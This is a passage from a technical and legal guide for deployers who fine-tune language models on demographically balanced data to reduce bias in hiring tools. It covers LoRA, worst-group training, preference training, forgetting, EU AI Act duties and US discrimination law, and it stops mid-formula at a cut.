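### How much of the model to train

Full fine-tuning lets balanced data change the model the most, but it also needs the most memory. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of Llama-2 70B, which has 70 billion weights. Storing just its gradients, the values used to adjust each weight during training, takes 130 gigabytes.

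LoRA needs far less. It leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to the original:

new matrix = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank, *r*, is a small number that the deployer chooses. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 4, *B* and *A* together have 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many. *B* starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the model the supplier delivered. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 50,000 models that people had tuned with parameter-efficient methods and shared on Hugging Face, and found that 96% used LoRA.

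Training only the final layer on frozen features takes even less compute, and it can be enough when the model already represents the right evidence. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on bird photographs in which 95% of the birds had their usual background. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining that layer on a small balanced set corrects the weights, and it worked better with photographs the network had not trained on. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*,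 tried the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

### Whether LoRA is less fair

Training so few numbers could in principle harm small groups. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which pruning (removing weights to make a model smaller) made accuracy less equal between groups. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four models and several tasks, including detecting hate speech and estimating age from photographs.

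LoRA was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning. With ViT-Base, a small image model, it was less accurate on Black faces in the age task, but the gap disappeared with a stronger model. Changing the rank made little difference to fairness. The training data mattered much more. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to translate into English from Turkish, whose pronouns don't show gender. With balanced examples, both methods produced stereotyped and counter-stereotyped translations about equally often. With stereotyped examples, both produced mostly stereotyped translations, though LoRA did so less often with Llama-2.

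*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) cites less favourable tests, in which LoRA preserved unwanted biases or failed to reduce toxic output, and in which the rank affected the results. Ding and colleagues also found that LoRA models' probabilities tended to cluster near 0 and 1, a sign of overconfidence. A deployer that turns scores into decisions should therefore recheck its cut-off after tuning.

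Developers can also use LoRA to correct bias. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods for developers who are not allowed to see people's sensitive attributes. A compliance officer trains a separate adapter (a set of *B* and *A* matrices) to recognise sex, and shares the adapter but not the data. The developers can then subtract this adapter from the model, train against it in alternating rounds, or penalise overlap between it and their own adapter. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women on four face tasks, in percentage points.

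| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Subtraction | Alternating rounds | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43.3 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Over 40 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Smiling | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the overlap penalty consistently reduces bias, but it made a large difference only for baldness. That result depends on very few people, since ordinary LoRA labeled about 8.6% of men as bald but only about 0.03% of women, probably fewer than ten women in the whole test set. Alternating rounds closed the same gap, but only 30% of the people the model then labeled bald were bald, down from 58%. They didn't test full fine-tuning or group-balanced data. Their printed formula for the penalty is probably a misprint, because it is smallest when the two adapters line up, the opposite of what they intend.

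### Learning rate and number of passes

A low learning rate preserves both a model's existing abilities and its biases. In the earlier example with two weights, a rate of 0.1 brought the group weight below 1 in seven rounds, while a rate of 0.01 would take 69 rounds.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and found that the learning rate mattered most. Taraghi and colleagues found less damage to fairness at a learning rate of 0.00002 than at 0.001, and similar results with one pass through the data and with five.

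Many more passes can be harmful, depending on how the deployer balanced the data. When Idrissi and colleagues reweighted the groups, accuracy for the worst group peaked early and then declined. Some models had memorised the scarce examples by then. When they instead deleted examples until the groups were equal in size, accuracy was steadier. A deployer can guard against a late decline by saving a copy of the model after each pass and keeping the best one.

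### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can overwrite things a model learned in pretraining, which researchers call forgetting. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured forgetting in a study of gender stereotypes, *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (September 2025). They trained BERT and Llama-3.2-1B on three kinds of news sentences: those with the gendered words swapped, those with the original gendered words, and those with no gendered words. They generally used 10,000 samples of each.

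Their measure of forgetting was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> ).

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gives to the *i*th of *n* tokens. Llama's perplexity was 19 before training, which means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 19 equally likely tokens. A rise means the model has lost some of what it had learned. The researchers also tracked the StereoSet stereotype score, where 50 means no overall preference, and performance on a separate task, classifying texts as positive or negative.

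In BERT, the swapped sentences brought the stereotype score to about 50. The sentences with no gendered words did too, although they tended to push the model into the opposite stereotypes. Those sentences couldn't have taught BERT anything about gender directly, so general forgetting probably weakened its stereotypes along with much else. This is another reason not to trust a score of 50 unless perplexity has stayed low. Swapped and unswapped sentences caused about equal forgetting, and the gender-free ones caused much more. The more BERT forgot, the worse it did on the separate task.

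The researchers then added increasing amounts of gender-free text to the swapped sentences. BERT's stereotype score stayed near 50, but forgetting increased and performance on the separate task fell.

Unlike with BERT, the three kinds of text had similar effects on Llama. Again, adding more text increased forgetting and lowered task performance. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from its original predictions. This penalty made little difference to forgetting in BERT, while in Llama it held perplexity to 40, still twice the original level, but prevented the model from unlearning the stereotypes.

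The study allowed up to 400 passes through the data, far more than most deployers would use. With a fixed number of passes, more text also means more weight updates, so the extra forgetting may have come from longer training rather than from the text itself. A deployer making a few passes over a small set should see less forgetting, and can check by measuring the model's perplexity on the same few hundred ordinary documents before and after fine-tuning.

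### Mixing in ordinary task data

A deployer may want to add ordinary examples of its task to keep the model good at it. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their extra text was general news. The greater danger is that ordinary examples bring the bias back. Suppose a balanced set has a correlation level of 50%, and the deployer adds past applications that have a level of 80% and as many "invite" labels as the balanced set. The combined set then has a level of 65%. Balancing the added examples too avoids this.

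Extra data can also dilute a correction. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned BERT on 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion, and the model scored 59.2 on StereoSet. When they added 529,581 sentences about body type, age and ability, the score was worse, at 63.9.

None of these studies identifies a best proportion. A reasonable trial would compare training on the balanced set with no ordinary data, an equal amount, and three times as much, using the same number of weight updates each time. The deployer can then use the smallest amount of ordinary data that preserves the abilities its product needs.

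### Minimising the worst group's loss

Balanced data change what the model trains on. A deployer can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over all *n* examples:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>; θ), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

Worst-group training calculates the average separately for each group *g* and minimises the largest:

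minimise max<sub>g</sub> (1/*n*<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>i in g</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>; θ), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

In the invented case below, Group A has 900 examples and Group B has 100. Training could change the model in either of two ways.

| | Loss, Group A | Loss, Group B | Ordinary average | Average with groups weighted equally | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
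| Change 1 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.155 | 0.575 | 1.10 |
| Change 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training makes the first change, which leaves Group B worse off. Balanced training and worst-group training both make the second. If only the first change were available, balanced training would make it, because Group A gains more than Group B loses, but worst-group training would not.

RobustDebias, a method from Gandhi and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. It groups sentences by subject, such as religion or race, rather than grouping people. A small network sorts the training sentences into clusters, giving extra weight to the rarer subjects, and training then concentrates on the sentences with the largest losses in each cluster. The table shows StereoSet scores after training on the 157,076 sentences.

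| Model | Ordinary training | Simple group method | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.9 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |

RobustDebias came closest to 50 in every model, and the models' language scores did not get worse. The simple method is harder to judge because its printed formula weights each group by its size, which gives the ordinary average. The researchers measured associations, not decisions, and they didn't compare RobustDebias with training on data balanced between groups of people.

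Another option is to add a penalty for unequal accuracy between groups to the ordinary loss. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes this for eye scans from patients who were 90.3% non-Hispanic and 4.3% Hispanic, so the majority dominates the average. The deployer sets the size of the penalty, and a larger one may reduce overall accuracy.

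### When balancing alone does as well

Idrissi and colleagues compared worst-group training with simple balancing on four standard tests. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and cue.

| Test | Ordinary training | Groups made equal by deletion | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds and backgrounds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
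| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Contradictory sentences | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

On the first three tests, balancing averaged 82.2% and worst-group training 81.3%, a difference well within the noise. Balancing by deletion was about seven times faster per pass.

The exception was a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading cue. Only 1,521 examples contained such a word and were labeled "entailment", so cutting all six groups to that size left 9,126 of about 206,000 examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing was too drastic because the cue appeared in only a small share of the data. Reweighting kept every example but reached only 69.6%.

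Many newer methods still haven't been compared with balancing by group. Neither Kamalaruban and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues tested it, so it is unclear whether their more complicated methods were necessary. A deployer that has group labels should try balancing first, and consider worst-group training if balancing would discard most of the data.

### Preference training

In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one. For example, a deployer might pair two draft references for a female surgeon, one about her surgical skill and one about her warmth, and mark the first as better because the model writes that kind of reference for men with the same record. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

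loss = −ln σ( β [ ln( *p*(better) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(better) ) − ln( *p*(worse) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(worse) ) ] ).

Here *p* is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the probability of the better answer rises relative to that of the worse one.

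Training on pairs of better and worse answers suits generated text. *FairLLaVA* (2026) mentions an earlier method that built such pairs from prompts with the demographic details swapped and had a teacher model rank the answers. The pairs also need balancing, because if the better answer always favours women, the model may learn to favour women in general.

General preference training doesn't seem to remove stereotypes by itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues report a StereoSet gender score of 71.8 for the base version of Llama-3.2-1B and 69.2 for the version its supplier trained to follow instructions. Taraghi and colleagues found that DPO did somewhat less harm to fairness than training on fixed answers, but their preference pairs were about general helpfulness, not bias.

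### How fine-tuning can add bias or weaken safety

Fine-tuning by the deployer may undo a supplier's work on fairness. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, showed this with a small network that predicts from census records who earns more than $50,000. They pretrained the network on 60% of the records with a penalty for unequal selection rates between men and women, then fine-tuned its final layer on the rest without the penalty.

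| Strength of the penalty in pretraining | Selection-rate gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 points | 17.1 points |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 17.3 points |
| 0.9 | 3.1 points | 17.2 points |

The gap ended up at about 17 points however fair the starting model was, so the new data determined its size. The network that began with a 3.1-point gap also became more accurate, which helps explain why training undid the correction. A foundation model may keep more of its earlier training than this tiny network did, but a deployer still shouldn't assume that a fair base model will stay fair after tuning on ordinary records.

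Taraghi and colleagues found similar side effects when they fine-tuned four language models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on ordinary, harmless conversations. They tested 235 tuned versions. In one test, a model might read a passage about a boy and a girl and then have to say who is bad at maths. The passage gave no evidence about either, so the right answer was "unknown". A quarter of the tuned versions lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on such questions, and a quarter of those based on Llama 3 8B lost at least 30. Across all the fairness questions, the largest losses were on those about sexual orientation and nationality.

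The effect on safety varied more. The researchers sent each version 330 harmful requests and had another model judge the responses. The share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the drop for versions of Gemma was significant. LoRA and a related method, IA³, usually did less damage than methods that train an artificial prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also lowered safety and fairness, so keeping sensitive subjects out of the training data does not prevent these declines.

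The training conversations probably included few examples of refusals or of "I don't know" answers. It seems sensible for a deployer to include some of both, spread evenly across groups, though Taraghi and colleagues did not test this.

### Warning signs during training

The deployer should track each group's accuracy on the validation set, because average accuracy can keep rising while results for one group get worse. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered more for choosing the final model than for training it. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method.

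A sudden preference for one answer is another warning sign. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on restaurant and shop reviews, then asked it yes-or-no questions about the reviewers' gender. The fully fine-tuned version answered "yes" more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time. Reversing the question didn't change the pattern, so the models were favouring a word rather than a gender. Such a model can have no gap between groups and still be useless. Counting how often it gives each answer, refuses, or says it lacks information would reveal the problem.

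Of the 264 models that Taraghi and colleagues trained, 10 produced invalid probabilities, mostly after training at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and data. Another 19 became so much worse at conversation that the researchers excluded them. A deployer that sees either problem should go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lower the learning rate before concluding that the data is at fault.

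## Using demographic data lawfully and knowing who is responsible

To balance data by group, a deployer has to know who belongs to which group. An employer's files may show an applicant's sex and date of birth, but they seldom show ethnicity, religion or disability. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, is hard to detect without group data, but that European data protection law restricts the use of that data.

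### Getting group labels, and the errors in them

Asking people gives the most accurate labels, but some will skip the question, perhaps because they expect the answer to count against them. The resulting error depends on how many skip it and how much their selection rate differs from that of the people who answer. If a fifth of a group doesn't answer, and the tool selects those people 10 percentage points less often than the rest of the group, the group's measured selection rate will be 0.2 × 10 = 2 points too high.

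Guessing the group from a name or postcode covers everyone, but some guesses will be wrong, and this usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. Take the earlier screening tool, which selected 45% of Group A and 24% of Group B. Suppose a program that guesses from names is right for 80% of each group, and the groups are equal in size. The tool then selects 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 24 = 40.8% of the people labeled A and 28.2% of those labeled B. The gap appears to be 12.6 points instead of 21. In general,

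measured gap = true gap × (share of real A members among people labeled A − share of real A members among people labeled B).

The error is much worse for a small group, because most of the people labeled B may then be misclassified members of Group A.

| | Groups equal in size | Group B is 10% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people labeled B who belong to B | 80% | 31% |
| Measured gap, when the true gap is 21 points | 12.6 points | 5.9 points |
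| Real members of B in a set of 500 people labeled A and 500 labeled B | 500 | 167 |

In the last case, a deployer would believe that half its fine-tuning set came from Group B when only a sixth did. The formula also assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool penalises distinctive names, the guessing program will mostly find the members of Group B whom the tool treats worst, and the gap could look larger than it is.

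A deployer can also buy a test set with group labels. The labels may be good, but the people in the set are not the deployer's own applicants. Such a set can show that a model makes more errors for one group, but not how often the product selects each group in practice.

Some methods need no real person's group label. In a paired audit or a set of counterfactual pairs, the deployer writes the group cue, so it knows the label for certain. However, these methods cover only the cues someone thought to write. Basu and colleagues' clustering method does need group labels, but only for the small set used to choose the final model.

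Developers can also leave the demographic labels with a compliance officer, as in the arrangement Kamalaruban and colleagues tested. The officer's data can describe different people from the developers' data, as long as the two datasets are similar. The officer also keeps the final classifier, which predicts a person's sex from the adapter's features. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since a developer with the adapter and some labeled examples could probably train a new classifier.

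### Europe's exception for correcting bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data only under specific exceptions. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so a deployer can balance fine-tuning data by sex and age under the ordinary data protection rules. Guessing ethnicity from names probably does not avoid the restriction, because the guess is itself information about a person's ethnic origin.

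The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it is therefore the provider of that tool, and the employers that buy it are deployers.

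Article 10(5) used to limit the exception to providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes tools for hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a(1) covers providers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a(2) extends the exception to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. This second group may use the exception only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a(2) does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

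Everyone who relies on the exception has to show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
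- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition gives deployers a legal reason to start with invented pairs. If a paired audit finds the bias and fine-tuning on counterfactual examples removes it, the deployer will struggle to justify collecting real people's ethnicity. If the bias appears only in real applications, the failed attempt with invented pairs is evidence that the deployer needed data about real people.

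The ban on sharing complicates hosted fine-tuning and the use of bought data. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* noted that the original exception did not let data brokers collect and sell sensitive data, and the current wording doesn't seem to either. For ordinary balancing, a deployer can use the group labels on its own machines to select or duplicate examples, then upload the examples without the group column. This works less well if the examples themselves reveal ethnicity, health or religion, as an application that mentions a religious charity might.

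Deleting real group labels also causes difficulty, because a deployer has to repeat its audit whenever the supplier changes the model and may then have to collect the labels again. It can, however, keep its invented pairs indefinitely. The deployer also can't use the labels for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later uses them for marketing, which would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

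The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities recommended tight limits of this kind, including a clearly defined scope, strict necessity and strong safeguards. Article 4a is separate from the GDPR changes described in ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. One of those changes concerns sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a permits deliberate use of such data to find and correct bias. The GDPR changes are only proposals, so deployers shouldn't rely on them as law.

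### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a model

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A deployer that fine-tunes a model could in principle become the provider of a new general-purpose model, and would then have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties would cover only the deployer's modification.

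In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies this only to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough test, the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission gives the approximation

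*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the computation, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a deployer fine-tunes this model on 10,000 balanced applications of 500 tokens each and makes three passes through them. That comes to 15 million tokens and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the threshold is 800,000 times higher. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the deployer could compare just the token counts, 15 million against a third of 36 trillion.

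If the deployer doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Even if a systemic-risk model had 10 trillion weights, the fine-tuning in the example would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/3,700 of the threshold. For these models, the deployer should also count the computation used to generate private synthetic examples, even those it discards, but with a set of this size the total would still be far below the threshold.

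In hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer has modified the model. The European Commission decides case by case, and one important factor is who controls the weights. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not reach the threshold, that the guidelines are not binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

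For most deployers, the duties attached to the finished system matter much more, and they do not depend on how much computation was used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it to filter job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it hasn't changed any weights.

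In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and wrote a checklist for a recruitment system built on a third-party model without fine-tuning. The company that builds the system has to show that it meets the requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, although the supplier holds much of the evidence. The Digital Omnibus requires a written agreement between the two about information and technical access. If someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that its system was not for such use. A deployer should therefore read the supplier's terms before building anything.

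A different rule, Article 25(1)(b), applies to an employer that buys a finished hiring system and fine-tunes it. The employer becomes the new provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment, though by analogy with the EU's general product rules the employer may not have to repeat tests on the parts it didn't change.

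Balanced fine-tuning could well qualify. CERRE gives retraining that changes accuracy across groups as an example of a modification that may affect compliance, and balancing is meant to change results across groups. A change that reduces bias may be easier to defend than one that increases it, but the test in the definition is whether compliance is "affected", not whether the system got worse. CERRE considers it unclear how the rule applies to routine retraining on recent applications, or to an employer that lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and such companies have an interest in a narrow rule. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

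The safest course is to plan for rebalancing from the start. The company that first assesses the system can describe the retraining it expects, the data it will use and how far error rates may change. Changes within that plan are much less likely to count as substantial.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, but fine-tuning it in 2028 might make the rules apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

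### Who answers for a hiring tool in the United States

US employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than others without sufficient justification. The leading case on AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, is mainly about disparate impact. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools rejected applicants because of race, age and disability.

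In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. A company that sells one fine-tuned model to hundreds of employers could therefore face a very large case over a single bias in that model.

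Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge also refused on 6 July to let Workday appeal immediately.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Judge Lin's order of 22 June 2026 let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The law can apply even to applicants who live in other states. The judge held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers. Lin also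 allowed a claim that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Deleting a disability column from the training data would not protect a deployer against such a claim.

These were preliminary rulings, and by July 2026 the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. They still show that a company that turns someone else's model into a hiring tool can't assume that only its customers will be held liable. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns employers that they may also face legal risk if a vendor's tool rejects too many people from a protected group. The rulings don't address whether the supplier of the underlying foundation model could also be liable.

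On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, to stop using disparate-impact theory. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue, as the Workday case shows. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer federal cases and more from states and private plaintiffs.

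Some local rules apply before anyone sues. New York City's Local Law 144, which Gao and colleagues mention, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. A company that sells or uses a tool in several places therefore has to meet the strictest rules that apply in any of them, whatever federal agencies do.

### Whether balancing is itself treatment by group

A deployer that gives one group's examples more weight is using race or sex to decide how its product will work. This could be challenged as disparate treatment, because the weights will foreseeably change who gets an interview, and some people whom the original model would have invited will miss out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, also bans employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests by race or sex.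 If the model's score counts as a test, separate cut-offs for each group look very hard to defend under that rule. A rejected applicant could argue that the rule also bars training a model to produce the same effect.

The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* supports some of this argument. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better than minority candidates. The Court held that this was illegal because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had kept the results.

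But under the same decision, an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Balancing a training set looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results, because it happens before anyone applies and the finished model scores every applicant by the same rule, without receiving a group label. If the original model treated a name as evidence of ability, removing that link means people are treated more equally, and applicants who benefited from the error had no obvious right to keep the benefit.

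The Workday rulings don't settle whether balancing is lawful, because the plaintiffs object to a tool that allegedly disadvantages them, not to an attempt to correct one. The answer probably depends on how the deployer balances the data. Counterfactual pairs seem the easiest to defend because they teach the model to ignore the group cue. Reweighting examples until the groups have equal selection rates is riskier, particularly if the deployer does it after seeing whom the tool rejected. The riskiest training set is one that overcorrects, so that the tool favours the group it previously disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

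European law leaves a similar question open. The Digital Omnibus describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, but Article 4a only permits the use of sensitive data. Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Act applies alongside employment and anti-discrimination law, which still governs how a company treats applicants.

A deployer can strengthen its legal position by recording, before training, the gap it measured, the evidence that the gap was an error, and the remedies it tried that relied less on group membership. After training, it should record each group's error rates, because any claim that balancing made treatment more equal depends on them.

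## Deciding whether the tuned model is fit to deploy

A smaller gap after training doesn't prove that balancing worked, or that the model is good enough to use. Ordinary fine-tuning might have reduced the gap as much, as it did for Whisper, and so might a better prompt. The deployer needs comparisons that separate these causes. It also needs to decide what standard the final model must meet before seeing any results.

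### Four versions on the same cases

The deployer should run the same test cases on the untouched model, the untouched model with a better prompt, a version tuned on unbalanced data and a version tuned on balanced data. The training data for both tuned versions should exclude the test cases and the job adverts and names in them. The two tuned versions should have the same number of training examples, the same training settings and the original prompt.

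The table gives invented results for a screening tool, using 5,000 counterfactual pairs with a different advert for each pair.

| Version | Only the Group A name invited | Only the Group B name invited | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 420 | 260 | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.2) |
| Better prompt | 400 | 270 | +2.6 (+1.6 to +3.6) |
| Tuned, unbalanced data | 360 | 290 | +1.4 (+0.4 to +2.4) |
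| Tuned, balanced data | 310 | 298 | +0.24 (−0.7 to +1.2) |

The balanced version improves on the untouched model by almost 3 points in total. Fine-tuning on the task accounts for 1.8 of these points, measured by comparing the untouched model with the unbalanced version. The remaining 1.16 points are the effect of balancing, since the two tuned versions differ only in their data. Comparing the balanced version with the better prompt shows what the deployer gains by building a training set instead of using the prompt, which is cheaper.

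The 1.16-point difference needs its own confidence interval. Both tuned versions processed the same pairs, so the deployer can subtract one version's result from the other's within each pair and calculate the interval from those differences. Treating the two versions' results as independent would give an interval from about −0.2 to +2.6, which means balancing may have had no effect. The paired interval will usually be narrower, because two versions of a model tend to make errors on the same applications.

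In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) show that the formula used to compare two models can change the result of a fairness test. They tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois set prices using a proxy for an area's racial make-up, by comparing two statistical models of the same prices. The usual formula, which treats the two models as independent, flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected formula flagged 16.

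Chance in training can also affect audit results. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to run audits that each recommended one of five training methods. Repeating an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time. A deployer should therefore train each tuned version several times before attributing an improvement to balancing. The released model comes from only one of those runs, and it has to meet the standard itself.

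The better prompt should be a strong alternative to tuning. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of Japanese résumés, found that five models favoured women and that an instruction to be fair did not fix this. It concludes that a remedy has to deal with the name itself. The version with the better prompt could therefore remove names as well as add an instruction, provided the deployer also removes names in the finished product.

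### Why "no significant gap" does not prove parity

McNemar's test finds no significant gap in the balanced version, but the interval shows how large a gap could still be there:

gap ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*) / *N*,

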